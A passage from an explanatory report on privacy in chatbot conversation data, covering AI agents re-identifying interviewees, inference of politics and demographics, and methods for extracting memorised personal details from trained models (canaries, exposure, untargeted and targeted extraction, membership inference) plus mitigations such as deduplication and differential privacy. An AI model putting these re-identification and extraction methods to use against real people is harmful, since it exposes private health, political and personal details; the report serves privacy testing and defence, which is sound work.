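| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking with Presidio | 62% |
| A small trained model chooses passages to remove | 35% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34% |
| The attacking model has instructions to protect privacy | 22% |

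After Presidio's masking, at least one configuration still identified 85% of the speakers. False details worked better, but 99 of the 143 people remained identifiable to at least one attacker. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details therefore don't reliably prevent identification when an agent has many other details to check.

The small model had learned from records of earlier attacks, including what the agents searched for. It removed 2.6% of the characters, compared with Presidio's 0.4%, and a corpus holder could run it without sending the text to another company. Its result suggests that choosing which details to redact matters as much as finding them accurately. The study did not measure how useful the shortened interviews remained.

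The instructions to protect privacy had the largest effect, but a corpus publisher cannot make an attacker use them. The 22% figure also overstates how well they protect people, because in 37% of the cases where the model declined to name anyone, its search results already contained the right name.

### Readers who already know something

Unlike an agent searching the web, which starts with no idea who the writer is, a colleague or relative already knows several facts and wants to learn the rest. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested what this kind of reader could learn from real WildChat chats.

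One test measured how often someone who already knew three randomly chosen facts from a conversation could find that conversation after redaction. The facts were reworded, and a search program picked the conversation that fitted them best. It picked the right one 97% of the time without redaction and 82% of the time after Microsoft's Azure tool had removed personal details. The best rewriting method, in which a language model repeatedly guessed the writer's attributes and then removed the clues, reduced this to 65%.

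The researchers then measured how much of the original conversation the matched record revealed. Their best-known figure, from medical exam questions about patients, is that 74% of the information remained after Azure's redaction. The result for WildChat was the same. The same method recovered only 85% from unredacted text, so Azure's tool reduced what this attack could recover by about 11 percentage points.

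Marta Ellison's colleagues would be readers of this kind. They could identify her letter without a web search, using facts they already know, such as her job, her earlier work at a dairy and her year away.

This test is harsh in that it assumes the reader's three facts all appear in the conversation. A real colleague would not know which facts to look for or whether Marta was in the corpus at all. Xin and colleagues also tried publishing artificial conversations from a model trained on the real ones. On average, these revealed only 17% of the original information, but their mix of topics matched WildChat's much less closely.

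### Inferring politics and demographics

A reader can also learn something sensitive about a writer without identifying them. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary online text, at a scale that would be impractical for human readers.

The most detailed recent test for political views is *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked GPT-4o whether American forum users were Republicans or Democrats. Their Reddit sample included about 1,000 people from a conservative community and 1,000 from a Democratic one. On their measure, random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect answers would score 1.

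GPT-4o scored 0.61 when given a user's comments from a single community on a non-political subject. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user from non-political communities. The score for political communities was only slightly higher, at 0.83. On the site Debate.org, arguments about religion revealed a person's party almost as well as arguments about politics did, while sport, music and films revealed less. The results held after the researchers filtered out hidden political content from the general discussions.

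These were forum posts rather than chatbot conversations. The Reddit users were committed enough to win approval in a partisan community, so moderates would probably be harder to classify. Lee and colleagues used models from 2024, and current ones may do better.

Single chats have given much weaker results. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested whether Kimi K2.6 could infer seven characteristics, not including political views, from PRISM conversations. For ethnicity, the model scored 68 out of 100, while always naming the largest group would have scored 73. That is a demanding standard, though, and the model beat random guessing for six of the seven characteristics. The researchers also turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs.

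The two findings are compatible because the tests differed. Lee and colleagues combined up to 100 comments per person and offered a choice between two equally large groups, while Kimi was given one conversation and had to choose among groups of very different sizes. A year of chats about religion, health and work could reveal much more than one chat about a recipe. Publishing a user number that links a person's conversations therefore increases the risk that someone will infer personal details about them, as well as the risk of re-identification.

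Inferences that someone belongs to a small group will often be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 writers support a small party, and a model classifies supporters and non-supporters correctly 80% of the time. It will flag 40 supporters and 190 other people, so only about 17% of the people it flags will be supporters. The model still exposes those 40, and the other 190 may suffer for a view they do not hold.

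### How much of the danger is memorisation

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!", argue that researchers worry too much about models repeating their training data. They list five ways in which personal information gets out:

- a model repeats training data;
- chats leak through breaches, court orders or consent that users did not understand;
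- an AI agent passes on private material while carrying out a task;
- a model infers facts that nobody stated;
- an agent gathers scattered public facts about one person.

They sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 48% dealt with the first problem, 44% with the second, and less than 8% with the other three.

The Anthropic Interviewer case supports much of the authors' argument. Li's agent needed only the published transcripts and a web search, so no improvement in Anthropic's model training would have protected those scientists. Xin's search program found conversations in the corpus itself. The paper counts are weaker evidence because they measure researchers' attention, not harm to people. Also, almost half of the 92% of papers in the first two groups concern leaks of stored chats, which the authors consider a serious danger. They object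 that this research mostly develops technical protections and does little about misleading consent or court orders.

Inference also draws on memorisation. The models in AgentDoxx that named people without a web search relied on what they had memorised about those people in training. A model that has memorised more public facts is better at identifying someone from an anonymous transcript.

Mireshghallah and Li accept that memorisation is a real problem in fine-tuning, the stage where companies mostly use chat logs, because developers often train on the same data several times. Their argument therefore gives anyone holding a corpus of conversations good reason to test for re-identification as well as memorisation.

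### Running a test before release

This kind of test produces a list of names matched to private conversations, which is what it is meant to help prevent. A few precautions keep that list small and make the result more informative.

1. Get approval from an ethics board, and decide in advance who may see the results, when to delete them and how many matches would stop the release.
2. Test exactly what the public would receive, including survey answers, dates and user numbers. Group each person's conversations together if readers could do so.
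3. Recruit some participants who agree to be targets and can say whether a match is correct. Where this is impossible, use invented conversations with known answers, as Wen and Li did.
4. Try several models, with and without web access, and repeat the runs. Include a reader who already knows a few facts about the person.
5. Have two people check each candidate against the evidence. Do not contact anyone who has not agreed to take part, and publish only totals.
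6. Rewrite or remove the conversations that identified someone, or restrict access to the corpus. Then repeat the test with a model that played no part in the rewriting.

The test can leak information. If the tester uses an agent hosted by another company, that company receives the transcript, and the agent's web searches reveal details from it to a search engine. Running the model on the tester's own computers keeps the transcript from the hosting company, but the searches still reveal details. The tester therefore needs an agreement covering both services, or should limit web searches to transcripts from people who have consented.

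Wrong matches need the same protection as correct ones, because publishing one could attribute another person's health problems or complaints about an employer to someone who never spoke to the chatbot. In AgentDoxx, agents often named a person who had nothing to do with the interview. Wen and Li withheld both their invented interviews and the answers because the interviews are based on real people.

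### What a failed attempt does not prove

Failing to identify anyone in a small sample doesn't rule out many identifiable people in the full corpus. If a tester attacks 100 randomly chosen conversations without success, the true rate could still be 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no identifiable conversations about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a corpus of 8,000 conversations, 3% would be 240 identifiable conversations. If the tester's attack works on only half of the conversations that a better attacker could identify, the number could be 480.

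An agent may also fail because it refuses the task. In the test by Lermen and colleagues, 22 of the 33 attempts ended in a refusal or no answer, which is different from searching thoroughly and finding nothing. Testers should count refusals separately, because another model may not refuse.

Test results also depend on the attacker. In the May study, one agent identified 26 speakers after Presidio's redaction and another identified 40. A test that uses an agent relying on public web pages doesn't measure what a colleague, a relative or an employer with internal records could recognise. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that redaction can remove details that someone has specified, but that private information in free text depends too much on context for anyone to specify all of it.

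A transcript that passes a re-identification test can also fail it later, when new information is published. In Li's study, the agent's seventh confident answer did not count as a success because the scientist's main project was probably still under review and no publication existed to confirm the match. But the agent had found earlier papers by many of the same authors, and once the new paper appears, anyone who kept the transcript can try again.

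## Testing a trained model for memorised personal details

A company can keep its chat logs private and still release a model trained on them, so checking whether personal details leak requires testing the model itself. Several research teams have planted invented details in training text and recovered some of them from the trained models. No comparable public result seems to exist for the large chatbots trained on their users' conversations.

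### Why a model stores a detail it cannot use

A language model uses the text so far to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Training adjusts the model to make the token that actually follows more probable. If Marta Ellison's letter is in the training text, each pass makes "Lund" slightly more probable after "my former manager, Peter". The model learns rules of grammar through the same procedure. Storing Lund's surname reduces the prediction error on Marta's letter, even though it does not help predict anyone else's.

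*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small model that predicts text one character at a time can memorise a personal detail. The researchers added a sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news. The trained model completed the number when given the start of that sentence and the first two to four digits. The model was too small to store the whole dataset, and the researchers had stopped training when it predicted new text best. Developers who watch only the average error can miss such memorisation, because one memorised number barely changes an average over millions of characters.

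Chatbot fine-tuning commonly scores only the chatbot's replies and uses the user's messages as context. In Marta's conversation, the reply is the German letter, which contains the same names as her English one. The model can predict those names by copying them from her message, so memorising them would hardly reduce its prediction error.

### Remembering, guessing and copying

A model may name someone's town correctly by guessing rather than by recalling memorised data. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) asked a language model where invented people lived. Even before fine-tuning, the model gave New York and Los Angeles for nearly everyone, so the researchers left both cities out of their results. Email addresses are also partly guessable, because many people base theirs on their names.

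The query can also contain the answer. If a tester removes Peter Lund's name from Marta's English letter before pasting it in, but leaves the name in the German translation, the model can copy it from there. In a sound test, the tester removes every copy of the detail from the query and measures how much better the model does than guessing.

### Canaries and exposure

Guessing is easiest to rule out when the secret is random. A canary is an invented secret that a tester places in the training data to see whether the model memorises it. The method of Carlini and Liu's team has four steps:

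1. Write a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is ...", and fill the gap with a random value.
2. Add the sentence to the training data once or several times.
3. Train a model with exactly the settings planned for the real one.
4. Calculate how probable the model finds the sentence with each possible value in the gap, and rank the values from most to least probable.

The canary's rank gives its exposure:

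> exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9.

| Rank of the canary | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 − 0 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 29.9 − 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 500,000,000 | 29.9 − 28.9 | 1.0 |

Someone who tried the values in order, starting with the one the model rates most probable, would find the first canary in one guess and the second in 1,000 guesses. Without the model, they would need about 500 million guesses on average. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed with the model.

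Exposure scores for different kinds of secret are not directly comparable. A four-digit code can score at most 13.3, because it has only 10,000 possible values. A nine-digit number with the same score would still take about 100,000 guesses to find.

A canary that never entered the training data is equally likely to land at any rank, so its exposure is as likely to be above 1 as below it. It has a 1 in 16 chance of scoring at least 4. Among 64 unused canaries, about four would reach that score, so a single result of 4 or 5 is weak evidence of memorisation.

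In one experiment, the inserted nine-digit number ranked as the most likely of a billion possibilities, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. But the number began with 2, and the most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so completing the sentence with the likeliest digit each time would have produced a different number. Exposure, which is based on this ranking, can therefore reveal memorisation that ordinary use would not, but it does not measure how often a chatbot will output what it has memorised.

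The same team tested Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. The researchers added random word sequences to about a billion training sequences, with each appearing between one and 10,000 times. They found no measurable memorisation of the rarest ones. Even those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which put them in the top thousandth of comparable phrases but well below the top rank. The team used the results to decide how to limit what the model could learn from a small group of users.

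### How the design of a canary changes its score

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, showed that a canary test can give almost any result, depending on how the tester presents the secret. In one experiment, the OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's GPT-OSS-20B model to sort bank customers' enquiries by subject. They added 64 canaries, each an enquiry with an invented customer name and a four-digit code. The reply always contained the code, but the researchers masked it in the customer's message in one of the two versions of the training data.

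They then tested the model on messages with the code masked:

| Customer's message during training | Appearances of each canary | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Code visible | 64 | Below 1.2 |
| Code masked | 16 | 13.3, the maximum |

A score below 1.2 is roughly what chance would give. When the researchers put a different code in the message, the model trained on visible codes always repeated the new one. Throughout training, it had produced the right code by copying it from the message, and had stored almost nothing.

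Marta's letter resembles the visible version because the names in the German reply were already in her message. This makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out, and Schwarzschild's team warns against treating such low scores as a general guarantee of privacy. When the team wrote codes in binary, so that the model had to convert them instead of copying them, exposure was generally between the two extremes.

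Training on conversations can be riskier when the chatbot remembers its users. In a sample conversation from Furukawa and Oprea, a user asks for an email to her doctor that mentions her date of birth, phone number and email address. She types none of them, but the reply contains all three. If a company trained a model on that exchange without showing it her stored profile, the model could reduce its error on those details only by learning to connect them with the rest of the conversation.

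A canary's exposure also depends on the other canaries in the same training run. In the banking experiment, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the canaries appeared equally often, but the median rose to the maximum when others appeared more often. Carlini and Liu's team had suggested planting different canaries at different frequencies to avoid training a separate model for each frequency. On this evidence, doing so can greatly exaggerate how well a model memorises rare secrets.

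Timing within training also affected the scores. Canaries that appeared eight times near the end of training scored 13.3 under one training schedule and 1.3 under another. A tester should therefore use the real training schedule and distribute the canaries through the training data in the same way as the real records. Even then, canaries made of random codes are an imperfect substitute for real personal details, such as a sentence about somebody's illness.

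### Untargeted extraction

Canary tests measure memorisation only of secrets that the tester planted. Untargeted extraction can find other memorised text. The tester has the model generate a large amount of text, picks out passages that look memorised, and checks them against the training data.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages, would reproduce its training text. They combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, and checked 100 passages from each of the 18 combinations with OpenAI's help. More than 600 of the 1,800 passages were word-for-word copies of training text, and in the most successful combination 67% were. One passage contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

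The 67% is a precision figure, not the share of its training data that GPT-2 had memorised. The team also found a memorised passage among 1,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published, so training text can come out when nobody is trying to extract it.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT while it was in public use. Their attack produced such text 150 times as often as normal use did, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis summarising the work. The further training that turns a language model into a well-behaved chatbot had not prevented the extraction.

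Nasr's team did not have ChatGPT's training data, so they compared its output with a large text collection of their own and searched the web by hand for 500 suspicious passages. They recovered pretraining text, not users' chats. Their method could hardly have confirmed a leaked chat, because a private conversation normally has no copy on the web to compare with the output.

Memorisation is easier to test after fine-tuning, because the tester knows exactly what the fine-tuning text contains. For *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three models on text in which each email address occurred only once. They first ran their test queries on the original models to check that they had not already memorised the addresses. Then they ran the same queries on the fine-tuned models and searched the output for any address from the training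 text. They acknowledge that their queries may have missed some memorised addresses, so the true rate could be higher than they measured.

A test that uses only one kind of query is more likely to miss memorised personal details. *Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models* (More, 2025) reports that an attacker who combines several queries, saved versions of a model and related models can recover personal information at 1.5 times the rate found in earlier studies.

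### Extracting bookings from a task bot

In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on MultiWOZ, a public corpus of 8,438 dialogues about topics such as restaurants, hotels and trains. The resulting booking bot keeps a running summary of what the customer wants, such as an expensive restaurant and a train to London for two. The researchers tried to recover these summaries from the training data.

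In both tests, the hypothetical attacker could query the bot and see the probabilities of its next words, but could not see the original dialogues. The attacker knew nothing about any customer in the untargeted test, while in the targeted test the attacker already had part of a real summary and wanted the rest.

The researchers ranked the results of each text-generation method by how likely they were to be training data and kept the top 100. The table gives the precision of the best combination in each case.

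| Attacker's information | Ranking method | Whole summaries correct | Single values correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard probability score | 26% | 67% |
| None | The researchers' own score | 42% | 76% |
| Part of a real summary | The researchers' own score | Over 70% | 100% |

The paper's abstract and conclusion give the targeted results. The conclusion gives 67% and 26% for the untargeted attack, although the team's own score did better. Precision was far lower without ranking. Ordinary sampling produced 336 correct summaries, and only 14% of its distinct summaries were correct.

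These percentages overstate the risk to individuals. A single value counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training data, so the name of a popular restaurant was a hit regardless of who had booked it. A summary counted if it matched any part of a real one. One recovered example, a train on a Friday for two people, would be easy to guess. The paper does not compare these results with a model that was never fine-tuned on MultiWOZ, so readers cannot tell how many hits were guesses. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included this public corpus.

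The targeted test gives more reason for concern because someone who knows part of a person's travel plan, perhaps from a leaked technical log, might use a bot to fill in the rest. But the researchers took the known parts from the training data, so the attacker in this test always had accurate information about a real record.

Zhang's team assumed that customers' messages could not leak, because the bot was not trained to predict them. This is probably too optimistic, since Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that such messages still influence how training changes the model.

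### Recovering one person's details

A targeted attack on a named person is closer to what someone might fear from a colleague. Furukawa and Oprea built such a test from medical and legal questions that people had posted on Reddit. They attributed each question to an invented person and used a language model to extend it into a conversation in which the user asked for help with tasks such as emailing a doctor. The chatbot's replies contained the person's invented details. Each person appeared in two or three conversations on average.

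The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model with public weights, for five passes over the data. The attacker always knew the person's name and could see the model's probabilities. In some tests, the attacker also knew the person's symptoms, their background, or the entire conversation with the personal details removed. For the medical data, the table shows how often the attacker's top 50 guesses included the correct answer before and after fine-tuning.

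| Detail | Name only, before | Name only, after | Redacted conversation, before | Redacted conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 2.6% |

Given only a name, the attack on dates of birth succeeded about 0.2% of the time, no better than 50 random guesses among 60 years of birthdays. Adding the redacted conversation raised the rate to 2.6%, which is still low but hard to explain as luck.

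If a company trains a model on the original conversations and then releases both the model and the redacted text, a reader can use the text to query the model for the removed details. A release team that assesses the model and the text separately will miss this risk.

Allowing 50 guesses makes the test lenient. An attacker could send a message to all 50 email addresses, but would learn little from a list of 50 possible towns. When the attacker knew only a person's name and the fine-tuned model had five guesses, it gave the right email address for 4.6% of people and the right city for 2.5%.

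The comparison with the original model makes the most difference in the legal data. After fine-tuning, the attack found the right city for 36% of people from the name alone. But it was already right for 30% when run on the original model, because many of the invented people lived in a few common cities. A tester who counted the full 36% as leakage, rather than the 6-point increase, would have overstated the leak about sixfold.

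Even the before-and-after difference may overstate memorisation. Fine-tuning could teach a model which cities are common in the corpus or how its email addresses usually look, which would improve its guesses about anyone. This may explain why the attack still found 22.3% of the cities when the researchers described a generic complaint, such as a headache, in the style of the training data. That was almost as many as with the person's real redacted conversation. Alternatively, the familiar wording may have helped the model retrieve details it had memorised with the name. Running the attack on similar invented people who were not in the training data would help to separate the two explanations.

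Furukawa and Oprea also tested other models. Fine-tuning lowered the share of email addresses found within five guesses by about 0.6 percentage points for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it by 13.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its commercial interface, and the share of email addresses found within 50 guesses rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. An attacker can therefore succeed without a copy of the model.

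### Invented patients in a medical chatbot

A test can also fail because the tester asks the wrong question. Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, fine-tuned a small medical language model with 347 million parameters on about 100,000 patient-doctor conversations. In 1,000 of these, they gave the patient an invented name and added a fixed-format sentence linking the name to the patient's disease or symptom.

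Given the beginning of that sentence, the model supplied the right symptom for between 0% and 0.22% of the patients, depending on the text-generation method. GEP, a program that automatically searches for extra words that make the model more likely to reveal a diagnosis, raised the rate to between 3.3% and 9.1% on the same model.

In a more realistic version, the researchers worked each name into the patient's own description instead of adding a fixed sentence. They developed a single query for all patients using half of them, then tested it on the other half. The best result was 4.5%, or about 23 of 500 patients.

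Some of these hits were probably guesses. A hit required only that the symptom appear somewhere in the generated text, and complaints such as abdominal pain and joint pain were common among the 1,000. In the fixed-sentence test, the program could try up to 140 versions of a query for each patient, stopping when one worked. Zhu and Tran acknowledge the uneven mix of symptoms, but they do not report how often the same method finds the "right" symptom for invented patients whom the model had never encountered. The search also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial chatbot operators would not normally provide.

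### Membership inference and false positives

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, a narrower question than extraction addresses. The result alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a chatbot only on its patients' conversations, showing that Marta's conversation was in the training data would reveal that she was a patient.

The simplest method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. Training lowers the perplexity of the training text, but ordinary text has low perplexity anyway. Carlini and Liu's team give the example of "Mary had a little lamb", which will have lower perplexity under a decent model than "correct horse battery staple" even if only the second phrase was in the training data. A tester can correct for this by comparing the text's perplexity with its perplexity under another model that was not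 trained on it, or with the perplexity of similar texts, as exposure does.

Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with summaries they extracted with partial information. The perplexity scores of real training examples and false ones overlapped completely. Ranking whole summaries by perplexity worked worse than ordering them randomly, because each began with text from the training data, which lowered the perplexity of the whole summary whatever followed. Their own score corrected for this but left some overlap.

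When few of the candidate conversations were used in training, most of a test's positive results can be wrong. Suppose a company used 100 of 10,000 conversations for training, and a test detects half of the 100 but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 50 conversations correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 9% of its positive results will be right. If it wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others, it will make about ten such mistakes, and 83% of its positive results will be right. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how reliable positive results are, so testers should report how many of the training conversations they detect at a very low rate of false alarms.

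The false candidates must also resemble the real ones. If the training conversations date from 2025 and the false ones from 2026, the method may succeed by recognising newer topics.

### Controls for a sound test

Each innocent explanation for a hit calls for its own control.

| What else could explain a hit | Control |
|---|---|
| The value is common, or easy to guess from the name | Put the same queries to the model as it was before fine-tuning |
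| Fine-tuning taught the model what is typical of the corpus | Query the fine-tuned model about comparable people who were not in the training data |
| The query contains the answer | Hide the detail, then repeat the test with a false value in its place |
| Enough attempts will eventually hit something | Allow the same number of attempts in every comparison |

A second model, trained with the same settings and the same data except for the people whose details are being tested, can replace the first two controls. Schwarzschild's team trained models without canaries for comparison. Training a second model is practical for a small fine-tuning run but rarely for a large one, where testers can use the original model and held-out people instead.

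Testers should build the comparison group from people who have no conversations in the training data. If one of a person's chats is in the training data and another is in the comparison group, the model may have memorised their employer from the first. Results for the training and comparison chats will then look alike, and the test will miss the leak.

A tester who extracts a personal detail should also check that it is real, because models can make details up, as in the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues. A match with the training data is enough to confirm a random code or an unusual email address, but not a first name or a big city, which could match by chance.

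### What a clean result means

A test that recovers no personal details puts an upper limit on the leak rate, as a failed re-identification attempt does. If a tester tries to extract details about 1,000 randomly chosen people from a corpus and recovers nothing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the same attack would succeed on no more than about 0.3% of the people in the corpus (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), which could still be 3,000 people in a corpus of a million.

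The calculation requires 1,000 separate people, because a thousand queries about the same ten would provide little information about everyone else. Random sampling can also miss a small group at much higher risk, such as users who repeated the same details in hundreds of chats, so it makes sense to test that group separately.

Above all, the limit applies only to the attack the tester ran. Zhu and Tran's simple query, with one way of generating text, found no symptoms for their 1,000 patients. By the arithmetic above, that attack should succeed on no more than 0.3% of similar patients. On the same model and patients, GEP found symptoms for 3.3%. Even if many of those hits were guesses, a tester who tried only the simple query should not have concluded that the model was safe.

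### What is known about large chatbots

Nasr's work shows that a large deployed chatbot could reveal text from its training data, but the text came from pretraining and the attack dates from 2023. The Smart Compose test covered private messages in a commercial product, but that product used a much smaller kind of model than a modern chatbot. Some developers have published memorisation tests of large models. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, Google measured the recovery of planted canaries from PaLM 2 and how often Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reproduced sampled training passages. None of these tests measured how often a chatbot repeats details from its users' conversations.

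The experiments on fine-tuned models also leave the risk in companies' chatbots uncertain. Larger models memorised more in Furukawa and Oprea's tests, which suggests that tests on small models may underestimate the risk. But they trained on a small dataset for several passes. A company may mix a user's chat with far more text, train on it only once and remove many personal details first, all of which should reduce memorisation. Nobody outside the companies knows which effect is larger.

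Outsiders would find it hard to measure how much personal information a chatbot has memorised. They do not know whose chats the company used, and they cannot check a suspected leak against the original conversations or compare the model with one trained without them. Some services also restrict access to the probabilities that many of these tests need. Furukawa and Oprea had to simplify their attack because Gemini's interface showed them only the 20 most likely next tokens.

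Chatbot companies could run most of these tests themselves. They could add canaries (made-up secrets) to the chats they use for training, try to extract details about random samples of users whose chats were used and users whose chats were held out, and publish the number of attempts and successes without revealing any conversation. Users could also type random codes into their own chats, allow training on them, and query later models for the codes. Finding a code would be strong evidence of memorisation, but failing to find one would prove little because users could not know whether the company had trained on those chats.

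## Training so that less personal detail is memorised

Developers can reduce how much a model memorises from conversations by changing the training data, settings or algorithm. Fixes made after training are less reliable. In one experiment, researchers removed some people's email addresses from the data and retrained the model, which then began to output other people's addresses.

### Repeated details

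Repetition is the easiest cause of memorisation to act on. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European court cases, emails from the energy company Enron and reviews of healthcare providers. The models revealed a personal detail about twice as often when it occurred twice as often in the training text. After ordinary fine-tuning, they also revealed some details that occurred only once.

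Conversations repeat details in easily overlooked ways. If Marta Ellison asks for four small corrections to her letter, the chatbot may print the whole letter five times, with both names in every copy. The format of the training data can add more copies. Zhang and colleagues point out that training a booking bot usually means splitting each dialogue into one example per turn, each with a summary of everything the customer has asked for so far. A price range from the first of ten turns then appears in all ten examples. They suggest training on whole dialogues instead.

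Software can remove exact copies by comparing whole texts, and near copies by looking for long runs of shared words. It should search across conversations too, because people paste the same document into several chats. This doesn't remove facts that are repeated in different words, so if Marta mentions Peter Lund in 40 different messages, all 40 will remain.

Each extra pass over the data also repeats everything in it, so with five passes the model trains 50 times on a detail that occurs ten times. Trainers should therefore use the fewest passes that give acceptable results. Chance also affects which details leak. In the experiments for *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, models kept losing some memorised email addresses and gaining others during training, so which addresses leaked depended partly on which saved version the researchers queried.

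### Model size

Larger models usually memorise more, but the effect varies with the data. From models trained on the court cases, Lukas's team extracted 9% of the personal details with the smallest GPT-2 they tested, 13% with the medium one and 23% with the large one. For the Enron emails, the figure rose only from 6% to 7%. A small team can reasonably choose the smallest model that does the job, but that model still needs testing for leaks.

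### Names that appear only in users' messages

Zhang's team assumed that users' messages cannot leak if the model learns to predict only the replies. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with documents rather than chats. People's names appeared in the documents the models read, but not in the outputs they learned to produce.

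The researchers used three datasets:

- about 30,000 artificial financial documents in seven languages, which the model had to classify by type;
- 2,553 German pathology reports, from which it had to extract facts about tumours;
- 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, from which it had to write a follow-up plan.

Most tests used the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which the researchers trained for 10 to 25 passes over the data. They then gave it the text just before a name and checked whether it continued with that name. An easier version of the test also supplied the name's first letter. The table shows how many different names the model produced for the discharge summaries.

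| What counted as a hit | Original model | Fine-tuned model, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| The right name | 1 | 0.8 |
| The right name, with its first letter given | 15 | 14 |
| Any name in the dataset | 719 | 1,081 |
| Any name in the dataset, with the first letter given | 3,974 | 3,640 |

The original model had almost certainly never encountered these private hospital records, so its hits must be guesses or copies from the surrounding text. Fine-tuning did not increase the number of different names that the model completed correctly, but the model did complete some of them more often, with 46 correct answers on average compared with 25 before. The increase to 1,081 is uncertain because the count ranged from 343 to 2,014 across the five runs. With a different query wording, the fine-tuned model produced 17,725 names from the dataset and the original model produced 17,282.

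The study's best evidence of memorisation is that the fine-tuned model assigned much higher probabilities to the real names. This could also happen if the model had learned how German discharge summaries are worded. On the financial documents, the share of names completed correctly rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%. The study gives good reason to test for leaks of users' messages, but its results suggest a small effect.

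Models reproduced names from English and Spanish financial documents more often than names from German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by two to four percentage points. The texts were artificial and the original model could already predict many of the names, so the gap may be weak evidence about real conversations.

The comparison of seven models from three families shows the same problem with guessing. Larger models are apparently just better at guessing names. Before any fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter Llama completed one name correctly, the eight-billion-parameter Llama completed 13, and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 completed 39. After fine-tuning, the number of different names completed correctly rose in only one of the seven models, from seven to 13, and fell in the larger Llama, from 13 to seven.

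Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) about tenfold. This does not refute the result from Lukas's team, whose models learned to predict the names themselves. Repetition probably matters less when the model has no reason to produce the detail.

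Training on users' messages as well as replies creates a clearer risk. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied models that start from blanks and gradually fill them in, in any order, whereas most chatbots write from left to right. They trained two such models to predict both sides of 10,000 exchanges. Given only a reply from the training data, one model reconstructed the user's message word for word in 3.4% of the short exchanges tested, and the other did so in 1.8%.

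Developers can avoid this by training only on the replies, but the model can still memorise details that the replies repeat, such as the names in Marta's German letter.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. The limit covers every detail in the record, including quasi-identifiers that redaction software does not recognise. Let D be a training set that contains a certain record, and D′ the same set without it. A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

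> Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. For example, S could be all the models that answer a certain query with Marta's email address. The chance of getting such a model with her record included is then at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus a small allowance δ. If the chance without her record is one in a million, the table shows how high it could be with her record, ignoring δ.

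| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 25 | 72 billion | No limit |

These are worst cases, and actual leakage is usually much lower. At ε = 25, however, the mathematics no longer promises anything useful.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Each step works as follows:

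1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each of the model's weights to predict that example better.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to C. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
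5. Change the weights according to the result.

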